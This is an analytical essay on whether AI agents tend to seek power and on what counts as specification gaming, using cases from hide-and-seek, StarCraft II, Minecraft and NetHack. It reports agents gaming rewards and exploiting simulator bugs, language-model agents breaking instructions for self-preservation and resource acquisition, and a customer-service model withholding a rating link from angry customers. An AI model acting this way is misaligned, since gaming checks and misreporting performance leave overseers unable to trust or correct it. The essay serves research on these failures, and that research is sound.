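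Suppose an agent is about to enter a room and stay there for good, and that each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent's power is the average reward of the best room it can reach, which is 1/2 if one room is open, 2/3 if two are open and 3/4 if three are. If one room is open, a key to two more raises the agent's power from 1/2 to 3/4, but the key is worthless to an agent that prefers the room that is already open. Because power is an average over possible goals, something can increase an agent's power without being useful for the goal that agent actually has.

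Turner and colleagues proved that if the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power for most ways of reassigning rewards among states. An agent that has shut down has only one option, so most reassignments favour staying on.

Thorstad objects that such counts depend on how one divides the agent's options into states. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reassignments then favour entering Dreamland. Defenders could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents harmless. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much alike, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

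He also argues that the number of possible reward functions is a poor guide to which ones training is likely to produce. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but a decent person's preference for helping is not just luck. Hide-and-seek can provide no evidence against this objection, because its designers chose the reward function.

### Useful goals and pursued goals

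Behind these objections is a distinction between what would help an agent and what it will do. Thorstad finds both in the standard statement of instrumental convergence, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and separates them:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

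Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Knowing that money would serve one of an agent's goals is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do if it has several. The argument that AI could disempower humanity needs a third, much stronger claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: that many agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

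Hide-and-seek provides some evidence for Goal Realization, but only for a few goals in one kind of world. Controlling boxes and ramps raised the reward that hiders and seekers could obtain. The agents also took control of these objects, which is an instance of pursuit. Hide-and-seek provides no evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which concerns how much agents would seek and what they would sacrifice for it.

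Agents in this experiment are unusually likely to pursue a strategy if it is useful for winning. The main game's reward depends only on visibility and a penalty for leaving the play area, so training strengthens whatever wins, and only the penalty counts against it. Running far away would help a hider stay out of sight, but a loss of 10 points makes it a poor choice. The penalty discourages a useful strategy, much as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks.

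An agent may also fail to pursue a useful means because it has not discovered it, a possibility Thorstad does not stress. For millions of episodes, riding a box would have helped the seekers, but they had not discovered how, so their failure to do it was not a sign of restraint.

Evidence that AI systems pursue instrumental strategies outside such games is recent. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested language-model agents on computer tasks with realistic files, policies and logs. The agents sometimes broke instructions for instrumental reasons, including self-preservation and resource acquisition. These violations were relatively rare and did not necessarily involve strategic planning against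 human interests. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, accordingly treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis to be tested case by case.

### The defenders' reply

Carlsmith anticipated part of Thorstad's objection. He grants that people often do not seek power, because of their ethics, the law and the effort involved, but argues that what they seek depends on how easily they can get it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system with greater abilities might find many kinds of power as easy to obtain as the cheque.

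Carlsmith also considers a system that pursues a flawed objective but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce this, since designers would penalise any power-seeking they saw. But the system would have to consistently overlook plans that it could recognise as useful, and Carlsmith suspects that this is delicate to achieve. He and Thorstad disagree about how reliably training will instil restraint. The hide-and-seek experiment does little to settle this disagreement, since nobody tried to train restraint into its agents.

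Tarsney (2025) gives a more formal reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He considers agents that maximise expected utility, and assumes we know so little about their goals that every outcome is equally likely to be the one they value. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A goal is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain to choose it.

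Whether power is convergent depends on how one compares positions. If one position offers every prospect that another does and at least one more, choosing it is strictly convergent, because the agent gives up nothing and the extra prospect might be the one it wants. If a position widens the agent's options in every direction, choosing it is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, though he concedes that the comparison idealises them. They help with almost any aim, whereas boxes and ramps are much more specialised.

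The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that some definitions make the value of power a tautology. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is worth having by definition. The value formula for resources is tautological in the same way, because anything with a positive value of control is worth controlling, other things being equal. Tarsney answers that his results are still informative because they imply that an agent may accept some risk or sacrifice to gain power. In hide-and-seek, the informative finding is that the agents came to control resources, even though this used steps they could have spent running away.

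Tarsney also limits his own case by proving that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, with three possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave an even chance of the other two. Another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it avoids that outcome for certain instead of with a probability of 4/5. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where it has a 3/5 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/2.

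Tarsney thinks the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. The prediction may be of little help in working out how agents will behave in a world where many of them limit each other's power.

He does not settle when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the reward function makes every gain for one team a loss for the other, so a hider that locks a ramp away from the seekers is responding to a conflict that the designers built into the game.

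## What counts as specification gaming, and whether simulator bugs belong to it

Hiders who force a ramp out through a wall gain at least as much as hiders who lock it away, but the designers never meant ramps to pass through walls. AI safety researchers use the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that earns reward in a way the designers did not want. They disagree about whether the term covers exploiting faults in a simulator as well as faults in the reward.

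### The definition

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when it was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

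A behaviour counts as specification gaming only if it earns the reward without doing what the researchers wanted. A robot arm that drops the block is incompetent, since it earns no reward. An arm that stacks the blocks by an odd route earns the reward and does what the researchers wanted, so its behaviour is unusual but not specification gaming.

Krakovna and colleagues use *task specification* broadly, to include the reward function, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards that designers add to help learning. A simulator error is therefore a specification error, and they list the exploitation of simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming. Their example is a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking as its designer intended.

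The broad sense doesn't fit the definition well, because the definition mentions only the specification of an *objective*. Suppose a hider pushes the ramps out of the arena and then stays out of sight for the whole episode. The hider has met its objective, which was to stay hidden. It has failed to achieve the intended outcome only if that outcome includes a condition on the means, such as staying hidden in an arena with solid walls. The walking robot fits the definition more easily, because its designer wanted it to walk and it slid instead.

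Krakovna and colleagues also accept that the same behaviour can be welcome or unwelcome, depending on why someone trained the agent. Researchers who develop learning algorithms often test them on Atari games to see whether they can solve difficult tasks. For that purpose, finding a loophole does no harm and is a sign of a capable algorithm. But it is a problem for anyone who needs the blocks stacked. The problem comes from the task rather than the algorithm, and a better algorithm can make it worse by finding an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

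### Surprise and Move 37

Some unexpected solutions are what designers hope for. The best-known example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind explains that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

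Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped Lego block at the other, but concede that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds.

The concession seems too generous for Go. The rules are short and complete, so a program can implement them exactly, and the designers wanted a win under those rules. Move 37 contradicted what experts believed about good play, but nobody had made those beliefs part of the task. The concession is more reasonable for a simulated world, where designers rarely write down all the rules they have in mind.

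Move 37 violated an expectation, which is a prediction of what an agent will do. An intention is a condition on what the agent should achieve or which rules it should follow. Dharna and colleagues describe the challenge for designers as building systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions". Surprise is weak evidence of gaming because it shows only that an expectation has failed.

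### The intended game and the implemented one

Comparing two games makes the definition more precise. Let P be the transition dynamics as the code implements them, and R the reward function as written. Let P\* be the dynamics of the *intended game*, meaning the rules and physics the designers believed they had built. Let U be a score for how well an episode achieves the outcome they wanted. Two kinds of error are then possible:

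- *Reward error*: R differs from U.
- *Dynamics error*: P differs from P\*.

For a given policy, write J(P, R) for its expected total score when it acts under dynamics P and R does the scoring, with any opponents held fixed. Training responds only to J(P, R), while the designers hoped for a high J(P\*, U). The gap between them has two parts:

J(P, R) − J(P\*, U) = [J(P, R) − J(P, U)] + [J(P, U) − J(P\*, U)]

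The first bracket measures the effect of reward error by scoring the same episodes in two ways, while the second measures the effect of dynamics error by applying the same score in two worlds. A *simulator exploit* is a behaviour whose success depends on a dynamics error, so its second bracket is large. Every simulator departs slightly from the physics its designers intended, but most departures don't affect who wins.

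The split can sometimes be made in more than one way. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to obtain items in the video game Minecraft without crafting them. When it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed its inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory. The agent could not use the item, but the reward function counted it.

Suppose a crafted item is worth 1 point. The agent scores J(P, R) = 1 but J(P, U) = 0, because it made nothing, and the formula attributes the whole gap to reward error. One could also go from the implemented game to the intended one by changing the dynamics first:

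J(P, R) − J(P\*, U) = [J(P, R) − J(P\*, R)] + [J(P\*, R) − J(P\*, U)]

In a Minecraft without the glitch, the trick would put nothing in the inventory, so J(P\*, R) = 0 and the whole gap now counts as dynamics error. Both attributions are reasonable, because checking the inventory would have been a sound test of crafting without the glitch, and the glitch would have earned no reward under a better test.

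### One term with several scopes

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases in a similar way. In one group, the reward signal is flawed, and agents exploit it while staying within the intended mechanics. In the other, the objective may be accurate, but bugs or omissions in the environment let agents reach it by unintended means. Dharna and colleagues count both groups as reward hacking, which they treat as another name for specification gaming. This scheme subdivides the 2020 concept without narrowing it, which is unsurprising given that Krakovna is a co-author.

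Other researchers use the term more narrowly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines it as exploiting a literal *reward* specification in a way that diverges from the designer's intent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function, and lists simulator bugs as a separate kind of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) divides reward hacking into six categories. Specification gaming is one, and physics glitches fall under another, "exploitation patterns". But the paper also gives specification gaming as a synonym for reward hacking as a whole.

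| Source | Name for exploiting a flawed reward | Name for exploiting a flawed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |
| Dharna and colleagues | Specification gaming, first group | Specification gaming, second group |
| Shihab and colleagues | Specification gaming, a kind of reward hacking | Exploitation patterns, a kind of reward hacking |
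| *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* | Specification gaming | Outside the definition |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Reward hacking | Simulator bug |

The narrow sense has the advantage of a formal definition, which Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. As Shihab and colleagues summarise it, a proxy reward is *unhackable* relative to the true reward if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This definition compares two reward functions and does not include a second set of dynamics. If the proxy and true rewards are identical, no change in policy can raise one return while lowering the other, so the proxy is unhackable however faulty the physics is.

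A hider that pushes ramps through walls would then be doing nothing wrong in the formal sense, although its designers plainly thought something had gone wrong. The broad sense counts such simulator bugs as specification gaming, but it depends on P\*, which designers seldom write down. It is still the more useful sense for simulated worlds, provided that anyone who uses it also names the error involved.

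### Two exploits in StarCraft II

Two cases from one benchmark show the errors largely in isolation. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and sees only that unit's surroundings. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, commands the other side. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

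The benchmark offers two reward functions. The default gives points for damage and for killing enemy units, plus a bonus for victory. The other gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Some enemy units have shields, which attackers must remove before they can damage the unit's health. The shields grow back if nobody hits the unit for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a unit's shield recover and shooting it down again, when they could have eliminated the unit.

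*SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, explains that the software divides the reward by the enemy's total health and shields plus any possible bonuses, then multiplies by 20. The return for a battle should therefore lie between 0 and 20, but regeneration can push it higher.

Suppose the enemy is one unit with 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and victory earns a bonus of 50 points. A team that kills the unit at once collects 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 points, which converts to a return of 20. A team that strips the shield five times and then runs out of time loses, but it collects 250 points, for a higher return of 25.

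This is a reward error. Regenerating shields are a normal part of StarCraft II, and Samvelyan and colleagues describe them, so P and P\* agree. If U is 20 for a win and 0 for a defeat, the losing team has R = 25 and U = 0.

A third team might strip the shield five times and still win. It would collect 250 + 100 + 50 = 400 points, for a return of 40. If the designers wanted only victory, this team has achieved the intended outcome, though wastefully. Samvelyan calls the behaviour poor gameplay but gives no win rates, so it is unclear how often the agents lost a battle because of it.

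The mathematics of reward shaping offers a remedy. Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. According to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it takes this form:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ assigns a number to every state, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. If φ is minus the enemy's remaining health and shield, and the discount factor γ is 1 for simplicity, then removing 50 points of shield earns 50 and letting them grow back loses 50, so the cycle earns nothing overall. The benchmark's reward gave points for damage but subtracted none when the enemy recovered.

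In the other StarCraft case, the hand-over, agents left the controlled area and the built-in AI fought for them. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in early experiments without reward shaping. If those experiments used the plain win-or-lose reward, R measured victory exactly.

Suppose the built-in AI wins 90 per cent of the battles it takes over. Running away then has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the intended game, where units obey only their learning agents, a team that runs away and never fights loses every time and gets −1. Both versions score wins and losses the same way, so the whole gap of 1.8 comes from an error in the simulator's dynamics.

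One could object that the designers wanted the *learning agents* to win, and that the reward failed to check who was fighting. If U counts only victories under the agents' own control, running away scores −1 under U even in the implemented game, and the gap of 1.8 moves to the first bracket. Where the gap falls depends on whether the requirement belongs in U or in P\*, which cannot be decided by arithmetic.

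A sensible rule is to put into P\* whatever the designers assumed would hold no matter what the agents did, and into U whatever they wanted the agents to bring about. By this rule the hand-over is a dynamics error, since the designers seem to have assumed that the agents would keep control of their units.

Their paper supports this reading. In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit under attack fires back automatically. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the learning side to limit the influence of the game's AI and encourage the agents to find strategies themselves. But the paper describes the finished benchmark, so they may have made this change only after seeing the hand-over.

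### Whether the repair decides the category

Dharna and colleagues classify the hand-over by how it was fixed. Because the researchers changed the code at the boundary, it counts as an environmental weakness, but if they had added a penalty, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward. This cannot be right as an account of what the agents did. If two laboratories observed the same policy in the same software, and one changed the boundary while the other added a penalty, they would have to classify the same exploit differently, and neither could classify it before choosing a fix.

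Most exploits can also be fixed by changing either the reward or the environment. The StarCraft designers could have penalised agents when the shields recovered, or switched regeneration off. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon to hit three targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Its trainers could have rewarded finishing, or stopped the targets from reappearing.

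Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat race that one has to consider the whole environment and not just the reward function. This is sound advice for finding exploits, because a reward error may do no harm until some feature of the environment lets an agent exploit it. But it doesn't show that a reward error is the same as an error in the environment.

Closing the gap at the boundary works whatever the payoffs are, but a penalty has to be large enough. Suppose again that handing over control is worth 0.8, and that agents who fight for themselves win only 20 per cent of their battles, which is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A penalty of 1 lowers the value of handing over to −0.2, which is still better than fighting. The penalty has to exceed 1.4 before fighting becomes the better choice. Even then, it only removes the incentive to exploit a dynamics error and doesn't correct the error itself.

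The choice of repair is still some evidence of what the designers had in mind. OpenAI's researchers put walls around a floor that had no edge, which suggests that they had always pictured an arena. But designers also choose repairs for convenience. StarCraft II is a commercial game, so outside researchers may find it easier to add a penalty than to change how the game behaves.

Dharna and colleagues make a better argument, that the boundary between their groups is fuzzy because reward and environment jointly specify a task. The Minecraft trick is a good example because it needed both errors, which made it a mixed case regardless of how it was later repaired.

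### Faults outside the simulator

One objection to the broad definition is that the real world has no simulator bugs, so we may learn little from physics engine exploits about agents that work outside a simulation.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction. Designers work with a simplified picture of the world, and an agent can exploit the places where that picture is wrong. The walking robot's designer made false assumptions about the simulated physics, and the designer of a traffic-optimising system might likewise assume that the routing software has no security holes. Designers usually don't realise they are making such assumptions, and they make more of them as tasks become more complex.

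The reply is strongest for agents that operate entirely in software, since a bug in a training environment is then much the same as a bug in a working system. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that language models have exploited flaws in the coding environments used to train them. It uses the term *deployment-time specification gaming* for cases where models exploit flaws in a task after training, when people are using them.

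A much older experiment shows the same thing in hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit with a steady rhythmic output, from ten transistors and no capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, generated candidate wirings. A computer set up each one on a real circuit board and measured its output.

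The score rose with the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. Layzell had found this necessary to start the search, because transistors are extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance. For frequencies above 60 hertz (Hz), the score also rose as the output came closer to 25,000 Hz and as it held steadier across 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them or a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench.

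The experimenters had guarded against one stray signal by setting the limit at 60 Hz, so that the search could not exploit the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. They had not anticipated radio waves from the computers. The experiment was physical and used no simulator.

### Where the argument falls short

The evolved radio involved a reward error as well as a false assumption about the world. Bird and Layzell trace the radio to a scoring function that rewarded amplifiers even when the output was noise. A purer case of a false assumption would be a circuit that picked up a steady 25,000 Hz signal from another device and passed it on. Its output would be what the experimenters had asked for, and their only error would be assuming that the circuit worked alone.

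A bigger limitation is that the exploit usually doesn't carry over to the real world, although the designers' mistake does. A real robot couldn't move around by surfing on a box. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, which isn't possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a policy will fail there, so outside the simulator an exploit of this kind is just poor performance.

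An agent can game the real world only by finding flaws that exist there, which takes either many attempts or a lot of prior knowledge. The evolutionary algorithm could make many attempts because each circuit took less than a millisecond to set up, and the measuring equipment then needed only 5 milliseconds to settle. Hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing, and a traffic system could not get that much practice in real cities. Agents built on foundation models may need far fewer attempts because they bring knowledge from earlier training, so the argument from failed abstraction is more worrying for them than for agents like those in the 2019 experiment.

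The idea of a failed abstraction also covers too much. The rule that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line was a simplification of Go, and AlphaGo won by playing where the rule was wrong. Failed abstraction explains why designers are surprised, but not whether the surprise is welcome.

Bird and Layzell, who reported the evolved radio, welcomed it because they were interested in how evolution produces new senses. They believed it was only the second device to construct its own sensor in a way comparable to nature, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. An engineer who needed an oscillator would have found the same circuit useless.

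### Intended outcomes in an open-ended experiment

Hide-and-seek raises the same difficulty, because Baker and colleagues had no practical job for the agents to do. They wanted to see which skills would appear through competition alone, and they hoped that physically grounded, open-ended environments could eventually let agents acquire an unlimited number of "human-relevant skills". If the purpose was to see what agents would invent, one could argue that every invention was intended and that the agents could not have gamed the experiment.

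For an algorithm developer, a loophole is a sign of success, and this view fits part of the experiment's purpose. But Baker and colleagues also claim that the skills competition produces are relevant to humans because the agents learn in a physical world. Even if it scores well, a strategy that works only because of an error in the simulator's dynamics adds little support to that claim.

The designers therefore wanted two things. Within the game, they wanted hiders to hide and seekers to find them, and a seeker on a moving box does find hiders. As researchers, they wanted skills that would make sense in a physical world. According to Dharna and colleagues, they hoped for strategies a human player might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics engine. A person might well put a box beside a wall and stand on it to look over, but could not glide across the floor on it.

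Most of the evidence for the second intention dates from after the behaviour appeared. Baker and colleagues complained of unwanted behaviour in a paper they wrote after seeing it, and they added the walls and the penalty for leaving the arena in response to hiders running away. Designers who know the results may describe their original intentions as clearer than they were.

The design of the simulated world is better evidence of what the researchers intended, because it came before the agents' behaviour. The researchers chose an engine that computes mass, friction and collisions, which showed that they wanted objects to behave like solid bodies. A ramp that passes through a wall clearly violates that intention.

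The designers' choice of engine is less informative about whether a seeker may push itself along on top of a box. They deliberately let agents move without pushing against the floor, and may never have considered what should happen when an agent stood on something else. If so, the intended game had no rule for that situation, and P\* was blank there until they saw the behaviour and decided they didn't want it. Such gaps are especially likely in an experiment designed to produce surprises, because its designers can't write rules for situations they haven't imagined.

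## Whether a behaviour can be both resource acquisition and an exploit

Box surfing gets seekers into shelters, whether or not the designers of hide-and-seek intended agents to ride boxes. Quanta Magazine presented it as innovative tool use and did not mention a fault in the simulation. Dharna and colleagues describe the same behaviour under a heading about agents that "break the simulator". The two accounts may seem to contradict each other.

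### The argument that the labels exclude each other

Writers rarely spell out the reasoning behind that suspicion, but it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A genuine strategy works by the rules of the game.
2. An exploit works only because someone implemented those rules wrongly.
3. So no exploit is a genuine strategy.

The argument applies to resources only if we add the premise that acquiring a resource is a genuine strategy. It then follows that no exploit can be resource acquisition.

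"The rules" must mean the same thing throughout the argument. If the rules are whatever the code implements, the code can't implement them wrongly, so the second premise is never true. "The rules" must therefore mean the rules of the intended game. Whether a genuine strategy has to follow those rules depends on what "genuine" means.

### Three meanings of "genuine"

The word can mean at least three things here:

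- *Effective*: the behaviour serves an end, such as raising the agent's reward.
- *Legitimate*: the intended game allows the behaviour.
- *Realistic*: the behaviour would also work in the world the simulation stands for.

A behaviour can be genuine in one sense but not in another. Running away for ever behind a box is effective, and it is realistic in that a person could do much the same with a large board, but it is not legitimate if the game is supposed to take place in an arena. Locking a box is effective and legitimate but unrealistic, since nobody can fix a box to the floor with a touch so that only their own team can free it. Forcing a ramp out through a solid wall is effective but neither legitimate nor realistic. AlphaGo's Move 37 was effective and legitimate, and realism does not apply to it because Go does not simulate anything.

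If "genuine" means effective, the first premise is false, because a hider that gets rid of a ramp by pushing it through a faulty wall achieves its goal as well as one that locks the ramp in place.

If it means "realistic", the first premise is again false, because endless running breaks the intended rules even though it would work in the real world.

If it means legitimate, both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but only because the definitions guarantee it. The extra premise is then false, because something can be acquired illegitimately. A burglar who gets in through a badly fitted lock and takes the silver has acquired it, despite having no right to it.

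The argument seems persuasive because readers can easily change what they mean by "genuine strategy" halfway through. They accept the first premise by thinking of legitimate strategies, then accept that resource acquisition is a genuine strategy because it is obviously effective.

The literature on AI risk allows a behaviour to be both resource acquisition and an exploit. Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts to gain or maintain power in ways the designers did not intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. His examples include hacking, breaking out of a contained environment, and acquiring money or computing power. A system that used a security hole to gain computing power would be doing both. Ramp removal fits his definition less well, because the fault lies in the simulated walls rather than in the hiders' objective.

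### What training passes on to the agent

A more direct reply to the exclusivity argument is that the designers' intentions play no part in the learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that the policy optimises the reward that was implemented, not what the designer intended. Dharna and colleagues likewise point out that human players may respect unwritten constraints through common sense or physical intuition, but an agent is bound only by what the code enforces.

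Even if OpenAI's researchers had hoped for box surfing, running the same code with the same random numbers would have produced a policy with identical parameters, because training depends only on the implemented dynamics P and the written reward R.

The value of controlling an object also depends only on P and R, given how the other agents play. So a hider that keeps a ramp from the seekers gains just as much whether or not anyone approves of the method.

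This reply is correct about the agents of 2019, but it is easy to overstate. Dharna and colleagues write that agents treat every quirk of their world "as a legitimate resource to exploit". "Resource" is fair, but "legitimate" suggests the agents have considered whether the quirk is allowed. A policy trained from scratch on positions and velocities has no information about what is allowed, beyond what the reward penalises and the physics prevents.

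Agents that start from a language model are different because designers can explain some of their intentions to them in words. In *AgentGarten*, each round of practice begins with a written task file that states the goal, the available actions and the limits. Such a file is unlikely to cover every rule the designers take for granted, but a model trained on a lot of text about games may be able to infer some of the missing ones.

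### What observers may infer

The best answer to this reply is that, although the learner cannot see intention, observers need to know what a success is evidence of. That depends on whether the agent succeeded in the way they assumed.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies the answers. The teacher rewards correct answers because they usually show that a student has learned the material, but copied answers earn the same mark without being evidence of learning. Similarly, a seeker's failure to enter a shelter usually suggests that the hiders have become good at building. If the hiders have pushed both ramps out through a wall, the failure may mostly show that the simulated walls are weak at the corners.

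*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* counts an action as a hack if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Neither condition depends on what the model gains control of, so a hack may or may not also be resource acquisition.

One test in that paper shows how a behaviour can be both. A language model acts as a customer service agent and is told to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate its performance. The researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for a belligerent customer than for a friendly one. A model that withholds the link from angry customers is gaming its rating. It is also denying them the means to lower that rating, so the link is a resource in the same sense as a ramp.

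Observers are right to care about intention, but it is a separate question from whether a behaviour acquired resources. Similarly, a teacher can conclude that a student learned nothing and still accept that the student got the mark.

Someone who thinks a behaviour can't be both could still object that people cite hide-and-seek as evidence about how AI systems will behave elsewhere. If an agent gains control only through a bug, perhaps its behaviour should not count as evidence of resource acquisition.

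How far this objection succeeds depends on whether the error affects how an agent gains control or what that control is worth. In ramp removal, it affects how the hider gains control. In the earlier example with one hider and one seeker, denying the seeker a usable ramp was worth 200 points to the hider. It would be worth the same in a game with solid walls and no surfing, where the hider could lock the ramp instead. Correcting the walls would therefore prevent ramp removal, but the hider would still have an incentive to deny the seeker a ramp.

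The spare box is an example of the second. With the ramp locked, access to the box was worth 100 points to the seeker, but only because the seeker could ride it. If riding were impossible, the box would be worth nothing to either side, because the hider would score +144 with or without it. In the real arena it might keep a little value, since a box beside a locked ramp would still give a seeker somewhere high to stand.

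A reward error can make a resource valuable in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, and ate it. This made the agent hallucinate, so other monsters kept changing their appearance. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the reward function registered success. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts. The mold it acquired was valuable for this task only because the reward function counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one.

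The objection therefore holds for the spare box and the mold, because agents would probably not seek them once the error is fixed. It is much weaker for ramp removal.

### Two questions about each behaviour

A behaviour can be both a "strategy" and an "exploit". It is a strategy if it gains or denies control of something useful, and an exploit if its success depends on an error in the dynamics or the reward. These criteria are independent, and the cases include all four combinations.

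| Behaviour | Gains or denies control of something useful? | Success depends on an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple running and chasing | No | No |
| Fort building | Yes: boxes, and the space they enclose | No |
| Ramp locking | Yes: denies seekers control of the ramps | No |
| Surf defence | Yes: denies seekers the spare boxes | No, but it is needed only because of one |
| Seeker trapping | Yes: denies seekers the food | No error reported |
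| Box surfing | Yes: a box | Yes for the ride, if the intended game excludes it |
| Ramp removal | Yes: denies seekers the ramps | Yes: dynamics error |
| Ramp launching | Briefly, while the seeker moves the ramp | Probably: dynamics error |
| Endless running | Yes: a box, but not the open floor | Yes: dynamics error |
| StarCraft II hand-over | No: the agents give control away | Yes: dynamics error |

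Fort building and ramp locking are clearly resource acquisition and not exploits. Agents can move boxes and ramps without pushing back against the floor, but a hider that had to push with its feet could build the same fort. Ramp removal is the clearest case of both, because with a single push hiders deny the seekers a ramp by sending it through a wall that should stop it.

In box surfing, the seeker first takes control of a movable box by ordinary means, just as a hider does when it fetches one for a shelter. The seeker then jumps onto the box and rides it, and only the ride is unphysical.

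Seizing the box is therefore resource acquisition, and the box is valuable because agents can ride it. Whether riding it is also an exploit depends on the intended game. Baker and colleagues later called riding unwanted, which would make it an exploit. But if the intended game had no prior rule about riding, whether it was an exploit was still undecided when the agents learned it.

Surf defence is easier to classify. Hiders lock the spare boxes by legitimate means, and the locks would hold just as well if nobody could surf, though they would then be unnecessary. Surf defence is a sound response to an opponent's exploit, but it is not itself an exploit.

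**Ramp launching.** Using an object does not always amount to acquiring it. A surfing seeker climbs a ramp that the hiders have locked, so it uses the ramp but cannot move it or keep others off it. A passenger uses a bus in the same way, while someone who drives off in the bus has acquired it, even if only temporarily.

If seekers bring the ramp to the wall to launch themselves, they control it while they hold it, as in ordinary ramp climbing. If the ramp were already at the right angle, a seeker could launch itself without acquiring anything. In both cases, the launch itself uses the ramp rather than acquiring it.

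In endless running, a hider carries a box away across a floor that should have had an edge. Taking the box is ordinary resource acquisition, because the hider controls it and uses it to block the seekers' view. Running across the endless floor is an exploit, but the hider doesn't control the floor, because it can't stop a seeker from following. The behaviour thus combines acquisition with an exploit, and either could occur without the other, since a hider could carry a box around inside a walled arena or run off across an endless floor without one.

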